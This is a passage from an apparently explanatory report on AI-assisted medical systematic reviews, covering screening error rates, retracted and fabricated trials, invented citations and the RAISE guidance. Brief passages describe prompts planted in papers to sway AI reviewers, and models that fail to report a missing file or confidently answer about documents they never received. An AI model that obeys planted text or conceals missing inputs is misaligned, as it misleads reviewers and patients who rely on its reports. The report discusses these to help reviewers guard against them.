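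Missing trials can also make the evidence look more certain than it is, as in the mometasone test. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes a sensible way to measure the effect of missed studies, in which researchers recalculate a Cochrane review without them and ask its authors whether their conclusions would change. But the researchers left the certainty ratings unchanged, so they would not have detected overstated certainty.

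Kop and Chapman point out in *Editorial Comment on Firth et al. (2019)* that the damage from a wrong number depends on the trial's weight, so errors in small trials have little effect unless they also inflate that weight. Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation does this. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* found statistical errors in 85% of the 20 most cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research. Confusing standard errors with standard deviations caused 60% of the standardised effects above 3.0, so it would be worth having software flag any effect that large.

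Wrong calculations can also create a benefit that the trials did not find. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* reanalyses a meta-analysis whose authors had calculated effect sizes inconsistently and counted one placebo group twice. After correction, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Misjudging a trial's risk of bias changes the certainty rating, but it does not change the pooled estimate unless the reviewers exclude high-risk trials. A panel may make a strong recommendation on weak evidence if the model is too lenient, or hold back a treatment that works if the model is too strict, as most were on RoB 2. Models have also overlooked reasons for doubt when judging a whole body of evidence, as in the MedEvidence test, but this leniency cannot be relied on to offset their strictness on individual trials.

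Most human extraction errors don't change a review's conclusions, partly because unrelated errors point in different directions and tend to cancel out. In the check of Cochrane reviews that Mathes and colleagues describe, no error changed a conclusion, and *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that missing and wrong data rarely changed the interpretation in that field. But a model that often omits non-significant results makes the same kind of error in trial after trial, and adding more trials to the meta-analysis doesn't correct that.

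### Retracted trials that reached guidelines

The best-documented route from bad data to guidelines starts with trials that journals later retracted. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, followed 1,330 such trials and found 312 of them in the meta-analyses of 847 systematic reviews. When they recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials, statistical significance changed in 16.0%, the direction of the effect in 8.4%, and both in 3.9%.

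Removing a retracted trial from a meta-analysis changes the result exactly as never finding it would, so these figures also roughly show how much a missed trial matters. Removing trials retracted for reasons other than bad data changed the results about as often as removing the rest. But the figures probably overstate the effect of missing one trial, because 14.7% of the meta-analyses included at least two retracted trials.

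Small meta-analyses were the most fragile. The direction of the effect also changed more often for harms (11.6%) than for benefits (8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them. A tool that misses a few trials may therefore distort a review's safety findings most.

Xu and colleagues found 218 meta-analyses, in 68 reviews, whose results changed substantially when retracted trials were excluded. They also found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews, though the advice in those documents did not necessarily depend on the results that changed. For example, one review of drugs for nausea after surgery compared droperidol with granisetron in 19 trials, and the risk ratio fell from 1.36 to 0.94 when only the three unretracted trials remained. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that result.

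The same guideline did call the safety of these drugs "well established", citing "valid meta-analyses". Journals had retracted all eight trials behind the review's figure for dizziness with droperidol. Cases with no valid trial left may make up most of the 218, since 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues collected consisted entirely of retracted trials. If so, losing a single trial seldom reverses a conclusion.

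The clearest link to a treatment choice is in infertility care. In four trials, women taking letrozole had an average of 0.40 fewer dominant follicles than women taking clomiphene (interval from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more). Without the one retracted trial, the women taking letrozole had 0.20 more (0.17 to 0.23 more). A 2019 guideline said that letrozole's class of drugs had no benefit over clomiphene and that doctors should not offer it alone to couples with unexplained infertility.

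That advice may still have been right, because more follicles do not necessarily mean more healthy births. The corrected interval is also suspiciously narrow. If the standard deviation were 1 follicle, the three remaining trials would have needed thousands of women in each group to produce it, so they may contain another error.

Errors could also bypass guideline panels, though this risk is so far hypothetical. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that systematic reviews feed AI systems that advise doctors, and in that case no panel would compare the review with other evidence first.

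### Who reads what

Suppose that a model misses 5% of relevant studies, a person misses 10%, and their errors are unrelated. In parallel screening, both read every record and the team keeps anything that either would include. It loses a study only if both miss it:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

In sequential screening, the person reads only what the model kept, so the team loses any study that either of them misses:

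1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

Of 200 relevant studies, parallel screening would miss one, a person working alone would miss 20, and sequential screening would miss 29. A team could truthfully describe either parallel or sequential screening as "AI screening with human oversight", so a review's methods section needs to state who read which records.

Teams choose sequential screening because it saves a lot of time. In their study of screening errors, Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 0.9 minutes to screen an abstract and 7 minutes to screen a full text. At 0.9 minutes each, one person would need 150 hours to screen 10,000 abstracts. In the earlier example, the model kept 1,086 of the 10,000, and screening those abstracts would take about 16 hours.

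A person screening in parallel with the model can save a little time by skipping the records the model kept, since those go on to full-text screening anyway. The larger workload comes at that later stage, where reading the 990 irrelevant records the model kept would take about 116 hours.

The 0.5% depends on the model's errors and the person's errors being unrelated. If the person is more likely to miss the studies that the model misses, parallel screening loses more studies.

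| Share of the model's misses that the person also misses | Lost in parallel screening | Lost in sequential screening |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated errors) | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Sequential screening improves slightly because the same studies account for more of the misses, but it still loses at least twice as many.

Vague abstracts cause screeners and tools to make the same errors. Training a tool on a screener's own decisions can do so too, because the tool may repeat the screener's mistakes. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, five teams trained the software on their real decisions, including the wrong ones. A language model that works from written criteria avoids this problem, but a badly worded criterion can mislead both the model and the screener.

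*Efficiency and Workload Reduction of Semi-automated Citation Screening Software* reports how older software performed on five questions for a clinical guideline. The software found 24% to 80% of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage. It found 75% to 100% of the studies on the final lists, so most of the records it missed would have been excluded later. But on the worst question it missed a quarter of the studies that the reviewers finally included, and with sequential screening nobody would have known they were missing.

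In data extraction, too, a person who checks someone else's work starts from that person's answers. This probably explains why having one person extract the data and another check it led to more errors than having two people extract it independently.

### People who see the model's answer first

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it, can lead human checkers to repeat a model's errors. The clearest measurements come from a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

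| Radiologists' experience | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists made about three times as many errors when the suggestion was wrong. If screeners reacted the same way to a model's rejections, they would miss about 30% rather than 10% of the studies the model missed, and parallel screening would lose 1.5% of relevant studies. A team can avoid this by hiding the model's answers until the screener has decided.

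The experiment is only a rough guide to review work. A reviewer who doubts a number can look it up in the trial report, whereas a radiologist has only the image. But a good extraction tool is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so reviewers see longer runs of correct answers and may come to trust it more.

Training doctors in AI does not seem to stop its errors from affecting their decisions. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Doctors assigned suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those assigned error-free ones. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

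*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times more likely, while wrong support reduced accuracy below that of unaided professionals. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help. A page number and quotation may therefore be more useful to reviewers than the model's explanation.

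*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt its assessments. I find this evidence much weaker, because if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who copied it and doctors who thought for themselves would have written similar notes. The result also doesn't show whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

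The best evidence from review work is still the study of Claude in six working reviews, where checked output had about as many major errors as human extraction. The study did not separately measure how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught. Careful checking is also slow, and took up nearly all the time in the test on cancer reviews. A better experiment would plant known errors, including missing values, in extraction tables and count how many the reviewers found.

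There is even less evidence about the effect on patients. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

### The harm from waiting

The alternative to an imperfect AI-assisted review is often an old review, which misses every trial published since its last search. When otto-SR and its human checkers updated 12 Cochrane reviews, the old versions contained only 56% of the studies counted as eligible in the update, and the statistical significance of results changed in three reviews. Even sequential screening with a 14.5% loss would have given readers far more of the evidence than the old reviews did. While a review is out of date, patients may go without a treatment that newer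 trials support, or keep taking one that those trials have shown to be harmful.

This is a strong argument for automation when nobody would otherwise update the review, but a weaker one when a team would have done so anyway. Most updates also do not change the conclusion much, and a flawed update can do harm that an old review can't, because its recent date leads readers to trust it.

A sensible compromise is to have a tool monitor for new trials and have people fully update the review when the tool finds one that could change the conclusion. If the tool misses a trial, the review stays out of date for longer, but the error doesn't replace a sound conclusion with a wrong one.

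### Fake trials, invented citations and missing files

Human checks can also fail because the material going into a review is false or incomplete. Some of these problems have already affected medical reviews.

| Problem | Status | Possible effect on a review |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted or fabricated trials | Observed in medical reviews | False results enter the meta-analysis |
| Invented citations | Observed in medical review articles | A claim rests on a study that does not exist |
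| Mass-produced weak reviews | Weak reviews observed in medicine, a flood of AI-written ones only feared | Guideline panels rely on poor evidence |
| Text planted to sway a model | Observed elsewhere, only feared in systematic reviews | A model includes a bad trial or rates it too kindly |
| Agents that do not report a missing file | Observed elsewhere | A trial disappears without anyone noticing |

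**Retracted and fabricated trials.** A model can correctly extract data from a paper about a trial that never took place. Of the retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied, 172 came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or authorship. Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, report that paper mills now use AI to produce papers at scale. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill and reports that clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them.

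Journals took a median of 21 months to retract the trials in Xu and colleagues' study, so reviewers could not have known about some of the retractions. But 38% of the affected reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of reviews corrected themselves after a retraction. Ordinary software could help by comparing a review's trials with a list of retractions every week. It would not catch fabricated trials that no journal has retracted, so reviewers also need to look for warning signs such as implausible data.

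**Invented citations.** *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 papers cited at least one study that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The paper found 4,046 invented citations in total, far fewer than the 146,932 that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimated for 2025 alone. The lower total may be due to leaving out references without a PubMed number. Yin also included preprints.

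In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview with 林 (2026), Topaz gives a rate of 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Review articles have longer reference lists, and many are not systematic reviews. Topaz also describes using an AI tool to polish a commentary and checking the citations repeatedly, but the journal's editor still found an invented one.

How often current models invent references depends on the task. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply the missing reference for each of 69 passages. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of responses. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had originally cited a fake reference, and there may have been no suitable real one. In *The shelf life of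 LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write short literature reviews and found that they rarely invented citations.

A working link does not prove that a citation is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 64% of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for invented papers led to unrelated articles. Even using AI only to format references can introduce fake citations. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the journal PNAS retracted a commentary after its authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into references and did not check the result.

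Invented citations are less of a risk to a meta-analysis than to the text around it, because studies found through a database search have real records. An invented study could still affect the pooled result if a team took its list of studies and their data from a chatbot.

**Mass-produced weak reviews.** Weak systematic reviews were a problem before language models. Wang and colleagues cite an increase from 1,024 systematic reviews in 1991 to 28,959 in 2014, many with poor methods. The October 3 edition of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a report that AI is flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research, but that report covers research in general, not systematic reviews specifically. Easier drafting will probably add more weak reviews, and guideline panels will have to spend longer finding the good ones.

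An author can put text in a paper to influence a model rather than inform human readers. Retraction Watch reported in November that prompts aimed at AI peer reviewers had reached published papers (the story also appears in its *Weekend reads*, 2026). A trial's authors could try the same thing to influence its risk-of-bias rating. Queen and Zou found that models have become less susceptible to such text but are not immune. Human checking helps only if the checker reads the paper independently, because someone who sees only the model's rating has no reason to suspect planted text.

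*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that an older model, o3, made up answers to questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time in OpenAI's own tests.

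In a review, an agent that could not open a PDF might leave the trial out or fill in its data from the abstract. GPT-5's exclusion of an eligible orthopaedic paper for having "no information" may have been a milder case, since it came with a reason that a person could question. The safest check is independent of the agent's own report. Ordinary software can count the files, confirm that each contains a plausible amount of text, and stop the review if a paper is missing.

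## The rules for using language models in medical reviews

Most rules for using language models in reviews come from the organisations that publish reviews. The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), last revised in March 2026. Under RAISE, a team can use a model for many steps of a review if people check the model's output or first test the model within that review. RAISE has no standard for how accurate a model must be, and reviewers have not agreed on one.

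### Who wrote RAISE

Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, describe how the guidance came about. People from three organisations began the work: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy, and an international network for automating reviews. More than 30 other authors joined later. The team surveyed people in the field, received 164 responses and posted a single paper in September 2024. In mid-2025 it expanded this into three papers:

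- RAISE 1 recommends what reviewers, methods researchers, publishing organisations and tool developers should each do.
- RAISE 2 covers building and testing tools. It calls for separate data for developing a prompt and for testing it, a precaution that almost no study in the survey of 229 reported.
- RAISE 3 covers choosing a tool and using it.

Thomas, the lead author, also leads the development of review software, and declared this in a talk on RAISE. That experience helps in writing such guidance, but readers should know about the role because RAISE influences which tools reviewers choose. For example, Cochrane scored the tools submitted for CESAR partly on how closely they followed RAISE.

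### Questions to ask before using a tool

RAISE 3 lists questions for deciding whether to use a tool for a task. Flemyng and Lenkewitz group them under five headings in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*.

| Subject | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the tool's intended use match the team's task? Does the team know the model version and the prompts? |
| Data | Where did the training and test data come from? Do they resemble this review? Did the developer keep them separate? |
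| Performance | Has anyone published a test that others could repeat? Is the result good enough? Could it change over time? |
| Usability | Does the team have the skills to use the tool? What does it cost in money and time? |
| Terms | Will the company train its models on papers the team uploads? Does the tool meet the team's legal and ethical requirements? |

Flemyng and Lenkewitz use an example of two medical students to explain the question about separate data. Kai scored 95% after seeing a leaked copy of the exam, and Ren scored 68% without cheating. Ren's score is the better guide to how a student will do with new patients. Reviewers usually can't tell which kind of score a language model has, because they don't know what was in its training data.

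After answering the questions, the team decides whether to use the tool, use it with extra safeguards, or reject it. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng recommends extra safeguards for every tool that relies on a language model, because people still understand little about how the models work. Reasons to reject a tool include the lack of a published test in a relevant field, performance claims based only on the developer's own studies, and a developer who doesn't answer questions. Asking developers is worthwhile, since some published missing information after Cochrane contacted them.

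Applied strictly, these reasons would rule out almost any new model, because independent researchers need months to test a model and publish the results, and its developer may have replaced it by then. Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers only to "consider" not proceeding, so it makes more sense to treat the list as warnings. A team that carefully tests a new model on its own review may understand its model better than a team that relies on a published study of an older one.

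### The five categories

RAISE 3 also places each combination of task and tool in one of five categories. The table gives the definitions, which Cochrane has reproduced, and the disclosure that Flemyng lists for each category.

| Category | How a team may use the output | What the team discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Directly, after accounting for limitations and possible biases | The use, with a brief justification |
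| Human verification required | After people have checked it, which usually means reading all of it | The justification and how people checked the output |
| Requires validation within the review | After a test in this review shows that the tool does well enough, for example about as well as people | Full details, including the test |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | As a starting point that people rework extensively, or as an addition to the usual method | Full details, including any test |
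| Not acceptable for use | Not at all | Not applicable |

The category depends on how the team will use the output as well as how accurate it is. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas, 2026) describes using a model to sort thousands of records into a rough map of the research on a subject. If officials and researchers use the map to discuss which question a review should answer, they can treat it as exploratory even if nobody has established its accuracy. If a funder uses the same map to find gaps and pay for new trials, the use is no longer exploratory and is unacceptable unless someone has shown that the map is accurate enough.

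The next table shows the categories for the main tasks. It combines Cochrane's excerpt from RAISE 3, dated February 2026, with examples from Thomas and Hair. The entry for synthesis comes from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by Nested Knowledge, one of the two companies in CESAR. The company warns that its reading may differ from what the RAISE team intended.

| Task | Tool | Category |
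|---|---|---|
| Getting a first sense of the literature | Search agents such as Elicit | Acceptable |
| Finding terms for a database search | Software that counts words and subject headings | Acceptable |
| Formulating the question and drafting the protocol | Language models | Verification |
| Translating a search query | Language models | Verification |
| Screening | Any AI | Validation |
| Data extraction | Any AI | Validation |
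| Judging the quality of studies | Any AI | Validation |
| Drafting text | Language models | Verification |
| Synthesising results across studies | Language models | Not acceptable, as Nested Knowledge reads it |

In the first row, "acceptable" refers to using search agents for a first look at a subject. RAISE 3 advises against using them for the formal search. This distinction matters because Elicit found only 39.5% of the eligible studies in Lau and Golder's test.

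The entry for synthesis is consistent with a slide by Thomas and Hair titled "Summarisation is not synthesis". According to Nested Knowledge, a model may still write code for a meta-analysis if the reviewer knows enough statistics to check it. The company also reads RAISE as advising against using a model to interpret results or summarise them across studies. It is therefore safer to have a model draft text that describes a single study or restates people's existing conclusions in plain language.

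### What verification and validation cost

Verification means that a person checks every output. In the test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on cancer reviews, extraction with a human check took 64.5 minutes, compared with about 240 minutes by hand. If those times are per study, a review with 20 studies would need 21.5 hours instead of about 80. Thomas and Hair list extraction under validation, but Flemyng accepts either verification or validation for tools that use language models.

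Validation means testing the tool on part of the review and then relying on it for the rest. Hollands and colleagues describe how this works for screening:

1. One person screens a first set of records, more than 100, and discusses decisions with a second person.
2. The model screens the same records, with a prompt that tells it to keep doubtful ones.
3. The team checks how many of the relevant records the model kept.
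4. If the result is good enough, the model screens everything else.

Hollands and colleagues warn that a tool can perform well overall but still do poorly on some kinds of record, such as papers that use another discipline's terms or reports with very short abstracts. They suggest testing the tool on a varied set of records.

At 0.9 minutes per abstract, screening 100 records takes one person an hour and a half. A sample of that size may be enough for a rough map, but if 1% of the records are relevant, it will contain about one relevant study. For a search with 10,000 records, two people would need 300 hours in total to screen everything. Screening a tenth of the records would take them 30 hours, but their estimate of sensitivity would be based on about ten relevant records.

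Validating a model's data extraction on a sample of studies, instead of checking all its output, may save no time in a small review. Checking the model's extraction for one study takes about an hour, while extracting the data by hand takes about four. In a review of 20 studies, extracting five by hand to test the model takes about 20 hours, as long as checking all 20, and leaves 15 studies unchecked. In a review of 200 studies, extracting 20 by hand takes about 80 hours, while checking all 200 takes about 200. Validation therefore makes most sense for large reviews, and for screening, where checking the model's rejections would mean reading nearly every record.

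### The joint statement and what authors must disclose

In November 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position in their four journals. The article is Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. Flemyng reduces it to four expectations:

1. Authors are responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI and how they use it.
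2. They can use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity.
3. They report its use fully and openly.
4. They use it with human oversight.

The four organisations also officially support the aims of RAISE, but nine of the statement's 13 authors helped write RAISE, so this endorsement is not independent.

Authors have to declare AI use whenever the tool "makes or suggests judgements". This includes decisions on eligibility, data extraction, risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings, synthesis, and text that sums up the strength of the evidence. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar. A declaration should cover:

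- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- the steps of the review in which the team used it
- the evidence that it works well enough, including any test within this review
- its limitations and how they might affect the results
- any interest the authors have in the tool, and who funds it

Flemyng and colleagues want authors to make these decisions while writing the protocol. They also recommend publishing prompts, outputs and code where practical. Publishing the outputs would help readers most, because another team could look for wrongly rejected studies without rerunning a model that may no longer exist.

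Review authors also follow PRISMA, which includes items on automation tools, and other researchers have proposed more detailed checklists. Under *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), review authors would report how many records were reviewed by people, by models and by both, how they looked for wrongly excluded studies, and any change in how they used the model after the review began. *ARISMA* (2026) adds guidance on when AI is appropriate and which decisions people must make, arguing that existing reporting standards do not cover this from start to finish.

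### Agencies that assess treatments

NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, has a position statement on AI. Its aims, quoted in a King's College London library guide, are to explain what NICE expects of people who use AI to produce or report evidence, point them to existing rules, and help NICE's committees and outside assessors critique such work. A company that submits an AI-assisted review to NICE should therefore be ready to explain how it used the tool.

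IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, does not appear to have published a formal position. It supported the work that one of its information specialists, Claudia Lenkewitz, did on RAISE, but that doesn't commit the institute to the guidance. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* reports that agencies of this kind lack detailed guidance and have not agreed on what performance is acceptable. A company that needs the same review for several countries is probably safest having people verify everything.

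American standards for systematic reviews date from 2011, and a National Academies committee is updating them. In *National Academies Call for Perspectives* (2026), Pierson announced the committee's call for comments, which closed on 2 March 2026. The RAISE team spoke to the committee on 23 April, according to the National Academies, and Thomas and Hair proposed the same four expectations for the new standards. The National Academies' project page, *Finding What Works in Health Care*, still listed the update as in progress that spring.

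### Human oversight or measured performance

The stronger argument for having people oversee every review is that a model may make the same mistake hundreds of times on a kind of paper that was missing from the test sample. A person who reads some of the model's decisions throughout the review might notice. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* also concluded in 2025 that people need to stay involved, but this is a weaker argument now because the paper's evidence came from models that developers have since replaced.

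*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of 51 recommendations for reviews in software engineering, sets stricter limits than RAISE. When reviewers synthesise findings in words or judge risk of bias and the strength of evidence, it would allow a model only to check their work. One reason is that software engineering has no agreed questionnaires for risk of bias, so nobody can measure a model's performance consistently. Medicine has RoB 2 and GRADE, but experts apply RoB 2 so differently that a medical team will have the same difficulty validating a model's ratings unless it first writes down its own rules.

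The argument for letting measured performance decide whether people must check a model's output is that people make errors too. Single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies in the Cochrane Crowd trial, and people who see a computer's answer first may just accept it. If a model does at least as well as people in a fair test, having someone read all its output may add a lot of work and catch few errors. The validation category in RAISE already follows this reasoning by allowing a tool that passes the team's test to work without a check on each answer.

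Lizheng Shi of Tulane University also starts from the fact that people tolerate human error, but concludes in *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (AJMC, 2026) that a transparent, well-documented process can serve as the gold standard. Good documentation lets readers find mistakes, but it doesn't prevent them, so a model could still reject a third of the eligible trials in a fully documented review.

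Supporters of oversight and supporters of measured performance may disagree less than they seem to. Flemyng writes that authors who meet the first three expectations also meet the fourth, because oversight is essentially a conscious, justified decision to use AI. By that definition, a team could validate a model on 10% of its records, let it screen the other 90% alone, and still claim human oversight. Many readers would assume that "human oversight" means a person looked at each decision. The four organisations could avoid this confusion by requiring authors to state which outputs nobody read.

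### Thresholds without agreement

A team that relies on validation has to decide what result is good enough. Both Flemyng and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how well a tool should perform or how confident reviewers should be in the result.

CESAR's limits could fill the gap by default, although its researchers chose them for one study. The limits have also changed since April 2026, when the minimum sensitivity for data extraction was 90% and the higher target was 98%. Flemyng's later article gives 92% and 97%, so a tool with a sensitivity of 91% would meet the earlier minimum but not the later one.

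Kitchenham and colleagues show that a poor standard can be hard to get rid of. Software researchers widely adopted a measure of error in cost estimates after a 1986 book promoted it. Others showed in the early 2000s that it was biased, but in 2012 researchers were still pointing out that people used it. Kitchenham and colleagues fear that weak methods for testing AI tools will spread in the same way. An arbitrary accuracy limit could too.

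Having no threshold is also risky, because a team can see its model's score and then decide that it is good enough. Flemyng advises teams to set their thresholds beforehand. The threshold should also depend on the review. Missing one trial of four can change a conclusion when missing one of 20 would not, so a single threshold for all reviews would be too lenient for some and needlessly strict for others. Until the field agrees on something better, a team could state its threshold in the protocol and give the reason for it, so that readers can judge both.

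### Who enforces the rules

RAISE is guidance, and enforcement depends mainly on journal editors. The four organisations can refuse a review that doesn't meet their expectations, but other journals set their own rules. Editors can check whether a disclosure is complete, but they will find it much harder to detect undisclosed chatbot use. The RAISE team has even less power over developers. It can ask them to publish their tests, and reviewers can choose another tool if a developer doesn't.

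Authors are accountable for their review, including any errors the tool makes, so they have a reason to check its work. But they often know less about the tool than its developer does. They can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and they may not know when the company changes the software around it. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that companies can change safety filters, hidden instructions and the handling of PDFs daily or even hourly without announcing it. A team could therefore validate a tool and get different results days later from a model with the same name. Rerunning a few of the test records periodically would reveal large changes, but reviewers have no agreed rule for how often to do this or when to repeat the full validation.

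Flemyng and colleagues hold review authors responsible for the content, methods and findings of their review, and tell them to follow the law on matters such as copyright and data protection. They do not say who would be legally liable if an error in an AI-assisted review harmed a patient.

The rules also have a gap for systems that carry out a whole review. Thomas and Hair recommend evaluating each tool in a multi-stage system independently. That would show which step is weak, but not how many trials the whole system loses. A team that wants to rely on such a system should also run some trials known to be eligible through every step and count how many reach the meta-analysis with the right numbers.
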